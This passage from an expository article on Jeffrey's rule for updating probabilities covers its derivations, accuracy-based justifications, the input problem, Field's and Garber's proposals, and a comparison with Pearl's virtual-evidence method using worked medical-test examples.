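Dietrich, List and Bradley derive the rule from two principles in *Belief revision generalized* (2016). They represent an input as the set of all belief states compatible with what the person has learned. For the gardener, this is the set of all probability distributions in which frost has probability .7. The first principle, responsiveness, requires the new beliefs to belong to this set. The second, conservativeness, requires the person to keep any conditional probability on which the input is "silent".

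A natural definition of silence makes the principles inconsistent. It calls an input silent on a probability if the input allows that probability to take any value from 0 to 1. Putting frost at .7 allows any probability for dead seedlings, so the gardener would have to keep her old .23. It also allows any probability for dead seedlings given frost, and any given no frost, so she would have to keep .75 and .1. But with frost at .7, these imply .555 for dead seedlings. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, under this definition, no rule that covers all of Jeffrey's inputs can satisfy both principles if there are at least three possibilities.

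They therefore adopt a stricter definition. An input is strongly silent on a probability if that probability can still take any value after the rest of the person's beliefs have been fixed in a way that fits the input. The gardener's input is strongly silent on the probability of dead seedlings given frost, because she can change it without changing anything else, and the probability of frost stays at .7. The input isn't strongly silent on the overall probability of dead seedlings, because if she fixes the probability of frost given dead seedlings and given live ones, changing the overall probability will in general move frost away from .7. With this definition, Jeffrey's rule is the only rule that satisfies both principles for inputs of Jeffrey's kind. When the input makes a proposition certain, the same principles give conditionalization.

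Responsiveness introduces the new value by requiring the person to accept any input. In the extreme case, the input contains only one belief state, and the person must adopt it regardless of what they believed before. Conservativeness preserves the person's old beliefs only on matters the input leaves open.

An example from Dietrich and colleagues shows how much can depend on the new probability, which the principles don't supply. Ann is deciding whether to hire Bob. She gives him a probability of 1/2 of being competent, and thinks that four in five competent candidates have work experience, compared with one in five incompetent ones. She writes to ask about his experience, and the poor English in his reply lowers her probability that he is competent to 1/8. She uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust her other beliefs to this change. When she reads that he has experience, her probability that he is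 competent rises to 4/11. She rejects him, because she would lose as much by hiring an incompetent candidate as she would gain by hiring a competent one.

The 1/8 is a stipulation. If the letter had lowered Ann's probability only to 1/4, the same calculation would give 4/7 once she learned of Bob's experience, and she should hire him. Both revisions satisfy the two principles, which don't determine how much weight Ann should give to Bob's written English. The hiring decision depends on that weight.

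### Accuracy

In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the norm that people ought to minimise the inaccuracy of their degrees of belief, meaning their distance from the truth. They derive the main principles of Bayesianism from this norm, but they find that Jeffrey's rule violates it unless rigidity is added as a requirement from the start. With that requirement, the accuracy norm is redundant, because rigidity and the new values already determine all the new probabilities.

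They measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the person's probability for each possibility and the truth, which counts as 1 for the true possibility and 0 for the others. Because the person doesn't know which possibility is true, the person uses their old probabilities to calculate the expected inaccuracy. The beliefs with the lowest expected inaccuracy are then the ones with the smallest sum of squared changes from the old beliefs. For the gardener, with frost at .7, these are the equal shifts in the table above. Their squared changes add up to .308, compared with .361 for Jeffrey's rule.

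The philosopher Ben Levinstein replied in 2012 that this alternative is an irrational way to revise beliefs, and he blamed the quadratic measure. The gardener example supports his view. The gardener began with a probability of .08 that there was no frost and the seedlings had died anyway, perhaps from slugs. Equal shifts reduce this to zero, so a pale patch on the lawn makes her certain that the seedlings are alive if there was no frost, even though nothing she saw had any bearing on slugs. The alternative rule also lowers her probability of dead seedlings given frost when frost becomes more probable, and raises it when frost becomes less probable. Armendt's refundable ticket exploits this kind of policy.

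A logarithmic measure avoids these results. It sets a person's inaccuracy at minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true possibility. By this measure, the equal shifts have infinite expected inaccuracy, because they give zero probability to a possibility that the gardener had thought 8 per cent likely. With frost at .7, Jeffrey's rule gives the lowest expected inaccuracy. So accuracy can support the rule, but only with a suitable measure, and someone unsure about rigidity might not agree on which measure is suitable.

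Neither measure supports the move to .7. Calculated with the gardener's old probabilities, her expected logarithmic inaccuracy is .87 if she changes nothing and 1.41 if she follows Jeffrey's rule to .7. The quadratic measure also favours no change. On both measures, any coherent set of probabilities has the lowest expected inaccuracy when the expectation is calculated with that same set. Her new probabilities would therefore come out best if she used them for the calculation, whatever they were, and her old ones are an odd standard now that she has looked out of the window.

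Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, offers a rival rule that also has an accuracy-based justification. He holds that a person's background beliefs should affect how an experience changes their opinions, and that later discoveries can undercut the support the experience gave. For example, if the gardener learns that her neighbour spread a white sheet on the lawn last night, the pale patch no longer supports frost as strongly. Konek argues that Jeffrey's rule does not properly account for either point.

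## Where should the new probability come from?

Jeffrey's rule carries a change in a few probabilities through to the rest of a person's beliefs, but it does not determine what that initial change should be. The gardener still has to decide how much a pale patch on the lawn should change her opinion about frost. Philosophers call this the input problem. Schwarz (2013), in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, introduces it with a person who looks at tea leaves and becomes confident that the stock market will soon collapse. Nothing they believed before supported a collapse, or any connection between tea leaves and share prices, so the new belief is irrational. But if they give the collapse a probability of .9 and then use Jeffrey's rule to adjust their opinions about jobs, house prices and everything else that depends on it, they have applied the rule correctly.

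Conditionalization handles this case better. If the person becomes certain only that the leaves form a particular pattern, and considered that pattern equally probable with or without a collapse, conditionalizing on it leaves the probability of a collapse unchanged. The person's old conditional probabilities determine how much the pattern changes the probability of a collapse. When the person instead uses Jeffrey's rule on the partition "collapse" and "no collapse", their old opinions don't restrict the new probability of .9.

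According to *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, a complete theory of learning from perception would start from a person's old beliefs and an experience, and end with the beliefs the person ought to have afterwards. Jeffrey's rule starts later, from the old beliefs and some new probabilities. The paper therefore distinguishes exogenous revisions, which come from outside the model, from endogenous revisions, which the model governs. The gardener's move from .2 to .7 for frost is exogenous, and the resulting move from .23 to .555 for dead seedlings is endogenous. Whether she ought to have a probability of .555 for dead seedlings depends on both revisions.

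### All the evidence, old and new

The simplest answer, which Carnap gave in his letters to Jeffrey and Wagner restates, is that the new value should rest on the "total evidence, old as well as new". On this reading the gardener doesn't ignore her forecast, because she has already used it to settle on .7.

The same observation can therefore call for different new values when people, or the same person at different times, already know different things. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, recounts an example from the psychologist Daniel Osherson. Someone gives rain a probability of .5, looks at a patch of sky and moves to .7. Osherson argued that if a weather report had first lowered this person's probability to .3, and they still moved to .7 after looking up, they must have seen a more threatening sky. Bayes factors support his argument.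 Going from .5 to .7 takes a factor of 2.33, which would only raise .3 to .5. Going from .3 to .7 takes a factor of about 5.4.

Wagner calls the assumption that the same new learning should always lead to the same new probabilities "profoundly mistaken". He credits Carnap with noticing the mistake first.

From Carnap's point, the gardener learns what her new value should take into account, but not how to calculate it. She learns only that she should move from .2 as far as the forecast and the lawn together warrant.

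### A fixed value for each experience

Schwarz thinks the new probability should depend on the old one, and so rejects the idea that every experience comes with its own probability, such as .6 for anyone who has a certain kind of glimpse. If that idea were right, the input to Jeffrey's rule would be easy to find.

Suppose two people take the same dim glance at a shirt, and a glance like that always sets the probability of blue to .6. The first has good reason to think the shirt is blue and starts at .95. The second saw it in daylight, thought it was green and starts at .05. Both end at .6, so they now agree, although neither has given the other a reason to change. The first has lost confidence after a glance at a shirt that, if anything, looked blue. The second has let a dim glance overrule a view in daylight.

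Skyrms noticed that fixed values would also let observations made in bad light count against well-supported theories. For example, a birdwatcher might give .8 to the hypothesis that all crows are black, and think that if it is false, three crows in four are black. The birdwatcher then gives .95 to the next crow's being black. It flies past at night, when colours are hard to see, and someone who knew nothing about crows might give .6 to its being black. If the birdwatcher adopts .6 and applies Jeffrey's rule, the probability that all crows are black falls from .8 to about .51. Petersen reports Skyrms's remark that he could "disconfirm lots of theories just by running around at night".

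The philosopher Marc Lange replied that if the bird looked about as any dusky object would look in the dark, the glimpse should raise the odds on black a little. With a Bayes factor of 1.2, say, the birdwatcher's probability that this crow is black rises from .95 to .958, and the probability that all crows are black rises from .8 to .807. Jeffrey's rule derives .807 from .958 just as it derived .51 from .6, so the error was in using .6 as the input.

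### Field's proposal

The philosopher Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that an experience fixes how hard it pushes a person's beliefs, and not where they end up. Each experience supplies a number α1, α2, …, αn for the members of the partition. If G1 stands for e raised to the power α1, and so on, the new probability of any proposition A is

Q(A) = [G1 × P(A and E1) + … + Gn × P(A and En)] ÷ [G1 × P(E1) + … + Gn × P(En)].

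The top line multiplies the old probabilities within each member by that member's G, and the bottom line rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing G1 by G2 gives the Bayes factor for E1 against E2. Each G is the geometric mean of the Bayes factors for its member against every member of the partition, itself included, so the Gs always multiply to 1. In Jeffrey's candlelight example, they are about 3.74 for green, 1.34 for blue and .20 for violet.

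A partition with two members needs only one number, because the second α is the negative of the first. The gardener's Bayes factor of 9.33 gives a G of 3.06 for frost and .327 for no frost, so α is about 1.12. Her new probability of frost is (3.06 × .2) ÷ (3.06 × .2 + .327 × .8), or .7. If her neighbour sees the same thing, his probability rises from .6 to .93 with the same two values of G. The imaginary neighbour's probability rises from one in a million to about one in 107,000, which seems a sensible response to a pale patch on a lawn.

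Field proposed his formula as a source for the input to Jeffrey's rule. The formula multiplies all the possibilities inside a member by the same number, so it respects rigidity. Entering the neighbour's .93 into Jeffrey's rule gives the same beliefs about the seedlings, with dead ones at about .71. Multiplying odds also makes the order of several revisions irrelevant, and Pearl's later method uses the same multiplication. Field's distinctive claim was that α measures the direct effect of a sensory stimulus on a person, so that the same stimulus has the same α whoever receives it and whatever they already believe.

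### Garber's objection

The philosopher Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980 that people can receive the same stimulus more than once. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of .5 that a cloth is green, and a glance at it in poor light favours green by a factor of 2. If the observer keeps glancing, and every glance is exactly like the first, Field's account requires the same factor each time.

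| Glances | Odds on green | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | .50 |
| 1 | 2 | .67 |
| 2 | 4 | .80 |
| 3 | 8 | .89 |
| 4 | 16 | .94 |
| 5 | 32 | .97 |

After ten glances the probability is above .999, so the observer has become almost certain of the colour by looking repeatedly at something that gave only weak evidence about it.

The arithmetic would be right for five pieces of evidence with independent errors, such as five tests on different threads by different laboratories. Glances in the same light, however, can share an error. If the lamp makes this blue cloth look green once, it will do so again, so the second glance will almost certainly match the first whatever the colour is. A fixed value of .67 for each glance would handle this case correctly, since the observer would reach .67 and stay there. But fixed values fail when people start with different evidence, a case that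 Field's factors handle well.

Wagner's reply to Garber, in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), keeps Field's formula but drops what he calls its "physicalist gloss". For Wagner, a Bayes factor represents what someone has learned rather than a stimulus, and people who have learned the same thing should have the same factors. Petersen quotes him as writing that "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so every factor after the first equals 1 and the probability stays at .67. Wagner later regretted that Garber's counterexample had led philosophers to ignore Field's formula altogether.

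This reply saves the formula, but the formula no longer solves the input problem. Nobody can determine the factor from the experience alone, because two identical experiences can have factors of 2 and 1. Carnap's advice about the new probability therefore also applies to the factor.

Petersen raises a further doubt about Wagner's view, borrowed from the philosopher Frank Döring. One person is almost sure that a shirt is blue and another is almost sure that it isn't. They glimpse it under a neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. The first should become less confident that it is blue and the second more confident. No single Bayes factor for blue can lower one person's confidence and raise the other's, so on Wagner's view they learned different things from the same glimpse. Petersen thinks this is right in one sense and clearly wrong in another.

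A finer partition removes some of the difficulty. Suppose the first person gives blue .9, green .09 and red .01, while the second gives blue .1, green .1 and red .8. Suppose also that, compared with a blue shirt, a green one is twice as likely to look this way and a red one is a fiftieth as likely. Applying these ratios to both people changes the first person's probability for blue from .9 to .83 and the second's from .1 to .32. They disagreed about what color the shirt would be if it weren't blue, and the partition into "blue" and "not blue" left out that disagreement.

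A partition of colours won't always be enough. An observer who thinks the lamp makes blue things look green also needs hypotheses about the lamp in the partition. Schwarz concludes that the usual examples of Jeffrey's rule are inadequate, since someone who sees a tablecloth in dim light should not update on colours alone. The partition must also cover the lighting, the state of the observer's eyes and even whether they are dreaming. Jeffrey had argued that people can rarely find a sentence that captures their evidence well enough to conditionalize on it. Schwarz argues that this is a much weaker reason to prefer Jeffrey's rule if people can rarely find a suitable partition either.

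### Redescribing the change as conditionalization

If the gardener had a proposition X that captured exactly what she learned from the lawn, she could conditionalize on X and would not need to supply .7. Theorem 2.1 of Diaconis and Zabell's *Updating Subjective Probability* states when such a proposition can exist. The theorem lets us enlarge the set of possibilities, so X can be something the person previously had no opinion about. We can then redescribe a change from old beliefs to new ones as conditionalization exactly when there is a fixed number that the ratio of new to old probability never exceeds, whatever the possibility.

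The condition is easy to meet. With finitely many possibilities, it fails only if a possibility's probability rises from zero. With infinitely many, it can also fail because the ratios of new to old probability have no upper limit. The condition is necessary because X has probability at most 1 given any possibility, so conditionalizing on X can't multiply any probability by more than 1 ÷ P(X).

We can see that the condition is also sufficient by constructing X for the gardener. Her ratios are 3.5 for the two possibilities with frost and .375 for the two without. We divide each by the largest, 3.5, and use the results as the probabilities of X under each possibility. X then has a probability of 1 if there was a frost and .107 if there wasn't. The overall probability of X is .2 × 1 + .8 × .107, or .286. If she conditionalizes on X, her probability of frost becomes .2 ÷ .286, which is .7, and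 her probability of dead seedlings becomes .555.

But we needed the .7 to construct X. If she had panicked and raised her probability of frost to .99, the same steps would have given an X that was certain given frost and had a probability of about .0025 given no frost. The tea drinker's .9 can be redescribed in this way too. The theorem guarantees that a proposition with suitable probabilities exists but doesn't specify its content, and nobody could use it beforehand to find out how much to change a probability.

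A redescription can help in advance only if the gardener knows, before she looks, what X is and how probable X is with and without frost. Sometimes people do know this. If she had a frost alarm that goes off on 90 per cent of frosty nights and 10 per cent of others, she could conditionalize on "the alarm went off", which would raise her probability of frost from .2 to .69. But for the view through her window she would need a probability for this exact pale patch given frost, another given moonlight, and similar pairs for every other way the lawn might look. Diaconis and Zabell thought that giving prior probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience would be forced, unrealistic or impossible. Petersen likewise sees the question as whether it is plausible to add such possibilities to the ones a person considers.

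Redescribing a whole plan is harder than redescribing a single change. If the gardener decides in advance what to believe after each way the lawn might look, she needs a separate proposition for each look, with exactly one of them true. Her old .2 must then be the weighted average of her planned new values, which is the same condition that protects her from the bookie. A tea drinker whose confidence in a collapse would rise whatever the leaves looked like can't satisfy this condition. But the condition doesn't rule out reading tea leaves, because a tea drinker can satisfy it by planning to go to .9 after some patterns and almost to zero after others.

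### Skilled judgement or a rule

Jeffrey was content for the new probability to come from skilled judgement. In Jeffrey's words, "the senses are not telegraph lines", meaning that perception does not give people sentences to condition on. The listener who becomes .9 sure that the voice is Gielgud's learned to recognise it by hearing the actor many times, and is mostly unaware of how that ability works.

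Others can still check that ability. We could play the listener a hundred recordings, half by each actor, and count how often the reader was Gielgud when the listener gave him .9. A tea drinker would do badly on a similar test, so a defender of Jeffrey can criticise the tea drinker without a formula for turning experiences into probabilities. Even a listener who scores well would have to allow for how common Gielgud's recordings are. If only one recording in a hundred were his, the same sounds would justify odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about .08. The test also needs a long series of similar cases, and the gardener may have only one pale patch.

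Schwarz thinks a theory of rational belief should explain why the tea drinker is wrong. A full solution to the input problem would be a function that takes a person's old probabilities and an experience and returns a partition with new probabilities for its members. He argues that no such function exists if people have beliefs only about ordinary matters and never become certain of a sentence that describes their experience exactly.

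His main argument uses Garber's example. A glimpse of a tablecloth raises someone's probability that it is green from .2 to .4, and an identical glimpse follows at once. The second glimpse should change almost nothing. But it should matter for someone who reached .4 another way, perhaps by reading a catalogue. The function therefore has to use the two people's other beliefs to tell them apart. The obvious difference is that the first person remembers the earlier glimpse. On Jeffrey's own account, however, this person can't say precisely what it was like. They may remember that the cloth looked somewhat more green than blue, but many different experiences fit that description, and a second look would add more after some of them than after others.

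Schwarz makes a similar argument about lighting. Someone who believes that the light is white should become more confident that the cloth is green, because white light and green cloth together make this kind of experience likely. For the function to reflect this, the person would need an old probability for having this kind of experience given white light and green cloth. Jeffrey denied that people generally have such probabilities. Schwarz adds that neither argument is conclusive.

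The argument from the second glimpse seems too strong if it is meant to rule out useful guidance. Someone who remembers only "I have already looked from this spot in this light" has good reason to expect little from another look, even without an exact description of the first. A rule based on such coarse memories would give approximate answers, but it would also let people conditionalize approximately, which makes Jeffrey's rule less necessary. More precise descriptions of experience would bring us closer to a rule for the input, but they would also reduce the need for an input.

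The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proposed a rule of this kind in 2014, called holistic conditionalization. The person starts with background theories about the situation and works out, for each theory, what they would learn from the experience if they were sure of that theory. They conditionalize on each theory together with what they would learn, then average the results, weighting each by the theory's old probability. Suppose someone thinks a room is equally likely to have normal or red lighting, and that one hat in ten is red, whatever the light. A hat looks red. If they were sure the light was normal, they would learn that the hat is red. If they were sure the light was red, they would learn nothing about the hat's color, and its probability of being red would stay at .1. Gallow's rule therefore gives a probability of .5 × 1 + .5 × .1, or .55, that the hat is red.

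*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* contains a strong objection to this version of the rule: no experience can change the probability of a background theory. In the example, the probability of red light stays at .5. But every hat looks red in red light and only one in ten does in normal light, so the look should raise that probability to about .91. The probability that the hat is red is then only .18. Gallow anticipated the problem and offered a variant that also reweights the theories by how well they predicted the evidence. Here, that means multiplying the old probability of each kind of light by the probability it gave to its own lesson, which is .1 for normal light and 1 for red light, and then rescaling, which gives .18.

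The paper's own solution keeps Jeffrey's rule and applies it to a partition of four combinations of light and hat colour, such as "normal light and red hat". After the look, the new probabilities are about .09 for a red hat in normal light, 0 for a hat of another colour in normal light, .09 for a red hat in red light and .82 for a hat of another colour in red light. If the person later learns that the light was red, the probability of a red hat falls from .18 to .1, as it should. The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that all four numbers are inputs, so the person has to judge how the light affects the look of the hat before using the rule. The rule then determines only the probabilities of other matters, such as whose hat it is.

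## Does "I am 80 per cent sure" state a belief or the strength of the evidence?

A nurse reads a medical test in bad light and says she is 80 per cent sure that the result was positive. She may be stating her belief that the result has a .8 probability of being positive, given everything she knows, including how rare positive results are. Or she may be stating only the strength of the evidence, meaning that what she saw favoured a positive result by 8 to 2, without considering how rare such results are. Jeffrey's rule needs the belief as its input, while Pearl's method of virtual evidence, published in 1988, needs the strength of the evidence.

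### Pearl's method step by step

Pearl developed his method for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A computer program can store the network's probabilities and conditionalize on whatever the user has observed for certain. The same step doesn't work for an observation that leaves the user unsure, so Pearl replaced such an observation with one that can be treated as certain.

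*An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks* (Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps. The user adds a node for the observation and draws an arrow to it from the uncertain variable. For the nurse, the uncertain variable is the test result, and the observation is how the test strip looked in that light. The user then estimates the probability of this look if the result is positive and if it is negative. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Finally, the program conditionalizes on the observation, which is certain because the strip did look that way.

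For a partition E1, E2, …, En, let λ1, λ2, …, λn be the probabilities of the observation given each member. The new probability of any proposition A is

Q(A) = [λ1 × P(A and E1) + … + λn × P(A and En)] ÷ [λ1 × P(E1) + … + λn × P(En)].

This is ordinary conditionalization written out. If O is the observation, then Q(A) is P(A and O) ÷ P(O). The only arrow into the new node comes from the uncertain variable, so once we know which member of the partition is true, the probability of O doesn't depend on anything else in the network. The probability that A, E1 and O are all true is therefore λ1 × P(A and E1). Adding the corresponding products for every member of the partition gives the numerator, and the same sum without A gives the denominator.

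Doubling every λ would double both lines, so only the ratios between the λs matter. The formula has the same form as Field's, with λ in place of G, but the λs describe how an observation depends on the facts, whereas Field's numbers describe how strongly a stimulus shifts a person's beliefs. Like Field's formula, Pearl's method satisfies rigidity, so it differs from Jeffrey's rule only in how it sets the new probabilities of the members.

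Ben Mrad and colleagues illustrate the method with a handwriting-recognition program that compares a blurred character with each letter of the alphabet and returns .8 for v, .4 for u, .1 for n and 0 for every other letter. These numbers can add up to 1.3 because they are probabilities of this blur given each letter, not probabilities of the letters. They also take no account of how common the letters are. Suppose that in the language of the text u is three times as common as v, and n is seven times as common as v. Multiplying each number by the letter's relative frequency gives .8 for v, 1.2 for u and .7 for n, which rescale to .30, .44 and .26, so the character is most probably a u even though it looks most like a v.

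### One test result, two answers

Jacobs works through an example of a disease that affects 1 per cent of people. The test is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 5 per cent of healthy people. Before anyone reads the test, the probability of a positive result is .9 × .01 + .05 × .99, or 5.85 per cent. A result that was certainly positive would raise the probability of disease to only 15.4 per cent, because the disease is so rare that most positive results come from healthy people. A result that was certainly negative would lower it to .1 per cent. But the person reading the test saw the result in the dark and is 80 per cent sure that it was positive.

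Jeffrey's rule averages the probabilities of disease given a positive result and given a negative one, with weights of .8 and .2, which gives .8 × 15.4 + .2 × .1, or 12.3 per cent. Pearl's method multiplies the old odds on a positive result by 4, the ratio of .8 to .2, and gives 3.1 per cent.

| Possibility | Old | Jeffrey's rule | Pearl's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | .0090 | .1231 | .0306 |
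| Ill, negative result | .0010 | .0002 | .0009 |
| Healthy, positive result | .0495 | .6769 | .1684 |
| Healthy, negative result | .9405 | .1998 | .8001 |
| Total for a positive result | .0585 | .8000 | .1991 |
| Total for ill | .0100 | .1233 | .0315 |

The two columns differ because they use different probabilities for a positive result. Jeffrey's rule sets this probability at 80 per cent. Pearl's method raises it from 5.85 to 19.9 per cent, so the result is still probably negative. The chance of disease given each result is the same in both columns.

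Jacobs also plots the answers from Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method for every degree of certainty from 0 to 100 per cent. Jeffrey's rule gives a straight line and Pearl's method gives a curve, and the two agree only at 0 and 100 per cent.

| How sure of a positive result | Disease, Jeffrey's rule | Disease, Pearl's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
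| 80% | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

According to Pearl's method, someone who is 50 per cent sure that the result is positive has learned nothing, because the look of the strip was equally likely either way. According to Jeffrey's rule they have learned a lot, because the probability of a positive result has risen from 5.85 per cent to 50 per cent. If they are 20 per cent sure, Jeffrey's rule triples the probability of disease, while Pearl's method reduces it to about a third of its earlier value.

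### Converting one method into the other

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analysed the two methods in one framework. Pearl's formula gives Jeffrey's answer when the λ for each member of the partition is its new probability divided by its old one, which Carnap defined as the relevance quotient. The quotient is .80 ÷ .0585, or 13.7, for a positive result and .20 ÷ .9415, or .21, for a negative result. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 64 to 1, and with that ratio Pearl's formula gives a probability of 80 per cent for a positive result and 12.3 per cent for the disease.

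Conversely, if we put Pearl's 19.9 per cent into Jeffrey's rule as the new probability of a positive result, we get 3.1 per cent for the disease. Each formula can therefore produce either answer, and the dispute is about what the nurse's 80 per cent means. The nurse's evidence favoured a positive result by 64 to 1 if the 80 per cent is a belief, and by 4 to 1 if it is the strength of the evidence.

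The gap between 4 and 64 exists only because a positive result was improbable beforehand. *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning* (Jacobs, 2025) uses an example in which the disease affects 10 per cent of people instead of 1, and the chance of a positive result is 13.5 per cent. Jeffrey's rule then gives a 54 per cent chance of disease and Pearl's method gives 26 per cent. The ratio that would make Pearl's method give Jeffrey's answer falls to about 26 to 1. If the chance of a positive result had been exactly 50 per cent beforehand, that ratio would be 4 to 1 and the two methods would agree.

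The conversion is useful because few programs accept a new probability directly. Ben Mrad and colleagues reviewed twelve programs for Bayesian networks in April 2014. Nine accepted a likelihood ratio, but only two accepted a new probability for a variable. Users of the seven that accepted only the ratio could still apply Jeffrey's rule by working out the ratio themselves.

### "All things considered" and "nothing else considered"

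Jacobs credits Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996) with naming the two readings, which also apply to the gardener's .7. A probability given "all things considered" can replace the old one, whereas a probability given "nothing else considered" describes only the new evidence, so we still have to combine it with the old probability.

Mistaking one reading for the other can make the doctor's answer too low or too high. Suppose the nurse knows that 94 in 100 of these tests come out negative and has allowed for it in her 80 per cent. If the doctor enters her figure as a ratio of 4 to 1, the doctor counts the rarity of positive results twice and gets 3.1 per cent instead of the correct 12.3. Now suppose she knows nothing about the patients and was describing only the faint line on the strip. If the doctor enters .8 as the new probability, the doctor leaves out the rarity and gets 12.3 per cent instead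 of the correct 3.1.

A follow-up question would usually show whether the nurse was stating a belief or the strength of the evidence. The doctor could tell her that 94 in 100 of these tests are negative and ask whether she is still 80 per cent sure. If she had already allowed for this, her answer shouldn't change. If she drops to about 20 per cent, she had been stating only the strength of the evidence from the strip. The doctor could also ask how often a negative strip looks like this one in that light, compared with a positive strip, and so get the ratio without relying on her belief about the result.

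If nobody can ask the nurse what she meant, there is some reason to suspect that her figure leaves out the base rate, which is the frequency of something in the population (here 1 per cent). To be 80 per cent sure after taking the base rate into account, she must have seen something 64 times as likely with a positive strip as with a negative one, and that is strong evidence to get in bad light. Jacobs also cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people are poor at taking base rates into account. Many people who say "80 per cent" may sincerely be stating a belief that they reached by thinking only about the strip. Their belief is then badly formed, and the useful part of it is the ratio.

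Even the ratio of 4 to 1 involves a guess, because the look of the strip can have a probability of .8 given a positive result without having a probability of .2 given a negative one. The ratio is right if, for example, the nurse reads 80 per cent of strips correctly in that light, whether they are positive or negative. It is also right if she reached her figure by treating the two results as equally probable beforehand.

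Jacobs speculates about taking a weighted average of the two answers, with more weight on Jeffrey's rule the more novel the evidence is. A doctor who can't tell what the nurse meant has another reason to average them. If the doctor thinks the two readings are equally probable after hearing her, the average of 12.3 and 3.1 gives a 7.7 per cent probability of the disease. This is a sensible estimate given the doctor's uncertainty, although neither reading alone supports it.

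### What each rule improves

Jacobs's distinction between correction and improvement rests on two theorems, which Jacobs and Stein (2023) state side by side in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*. He thinks of Jeffrey's input as a surprising state of affairs to which a person must adjust, and of Pearl's as additional information that the person factors in. He admits that this guidance is vague, though the theorems are exact.

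Jeffrey's rule never raises the divergence between the input and what a person's beliefs predict, as with the measles survey. Pearl's method never lowers the average probability that those beliefs give to the evidence, which Jacobs calls the validity of the evidence. For the nurse, the prediction concerns a fresh test on the same patient, not the test already taken. The validity of her evidence is .8 times the predicted probability of a positive result plus .2 times that of a negative one. Here are both quantities for the disease that affects 1 per cent of people.

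| | Before | After Jeffrey's rule | After Pearl's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | .010 | .123 | .031 |
| Positive result on a fresh test | .059 | .155 | .077 |
| Validity of the evidence | .235 | .293 | .246 |
| Divergence from the 80–20 split | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.57 |

Both methods improve both quantities here, and Jeffrey's rule does better than Pearl's method even on validity. That doesn't make it the better method, because each theorem guarantees only that one quantity won't get worse, and a doctor who declared the patient certainly ill would achieve a higher validity than either method. Coming closer to an 80–20 split is also a good aim only if there is reason to expect that 80 per cent of such tests would be positive, and there is no such reason if the 80 per cent describes a poor view of one strip.

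In his 2025 account, Jacobs also distinguishes the two cases by who sets the uncertainty. With Pearl's method it is the tester, who knows how reliable the reading was, and with Jeffrey's rule it is the evaluator, who has a view about what the result was. This fits the nurse well if she only reads strips and the doctor does the evaluating, but one person can do both jobs. Jacobs also suggests, as a guess for cognitive scientists to examine, that the human mind works more like Jeffrey's rule, because the order in which people receive information affects what they make of it.

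### How specialists answered

Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, put a related problem to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics, and seventeen replied. A disease affects 5 per cent of people. A test is positive for 90 per cent of the ill and negative for 60 per cent of the healthy. Three tests give two positive results and one negative. Jacobs asked how likely this outcome was, how probable the disease was given that outcome, and how likely the same outcome would be if someone repeated the three tests starting from the new probability. He didn't say whether one person took all three tests. Respondents had to choose an interpretation and explain it.

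| | Treating the tests separately (Jeffrey) | Combining them for one person (Pearl) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the outcome | .312 | .286 |
| New probability of disease | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Likelihood of the same outcome again | .322 | .286 |

For the Jeffrey column, we calculate the likelihood as if a new person from the population took each test. A positive result has a chance of .425, so two positives and a negative have a chance of 3 × .425 × .425 × .575, where the 3 counts the possible orders. In the Pearl column, one person takes all three tests, so we multiply the chances of the three results separately for an ill person and for a healthy person, then average the two products.

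Respondents in AI mostly used Pearl's approach for both the likelihood and the update. Those in medical statistics mostly treated the tests separately when calculating the likelihood, but none of the seventeen used Jeffrey's rule to update. Three of the statisticians combined the separate likelihood with Pearl's update. Their answers imply that learning from the outcome lowered its probability from .312 to .308. Jacobs chose the numbers to produce this result, because he thinks learning from evidence should make that evidence more likely. Combining Pearl's likelihood with Jeffrey's update also lowers the probability, from .2858 to .2847.

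Jacobs says the survey was small and not systematic, and it doesn't show how people understand "80 per cent sure". The three results were certain, and the respondents disagreed about whether "two out of three" describes a person or a population.

For one person, ordinary conditionalization on the two positive results and one negative lowers the probability of disease from 5 to 4.3 per cent. Each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 2.25, but the negative result divides them by 6, because ill people rarely test negative. Together the three results multiply the odds by .84. Jacobs thinks that a higher probability makes more sense, since two-thirds of the results were positive and only 42.5 per cent were expected to be, but that reasoning works for a population and not for one patient.

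Jacobs and Stein use the same three results with a better test, which is negative for 95 per cent of healthy people. They wrote three short programs to calculate the probability of the disease. The first conditionalizes on each result in turn and gives 64 per cent. The second uses Jeffrey's rule, with two-thirds as the new probability of a positive result, and gives 33 per cent. The third makes a single update by Pearl's method, with a ratio of 2 to 1, and gives 9 per cent. With 2,000 positive results and 1,000 negative ones, the first program would give almost 100 per cent, while the others would still give 33 and 9. A ratio or a share does not show how many tests produced it, so someone who reports only "two-thirds positive" leaves out most of what the tests showed about one patient.

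### A guideline for three kinds of statement

Users of statistical models need to know which method to apply to a number reported with an error. Munk, Mead and Wood (2023), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, complain that most earlier comparisons give no definite answer. They propose choosing the method that matches the literal wording of a statement, and they offer this as a way to proceed, not as a fundamental truth.

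| What the statement gives | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for the observed quantity, based on outside evidence | "The probability that the result was positive is .8" | Jeffrey's rule |
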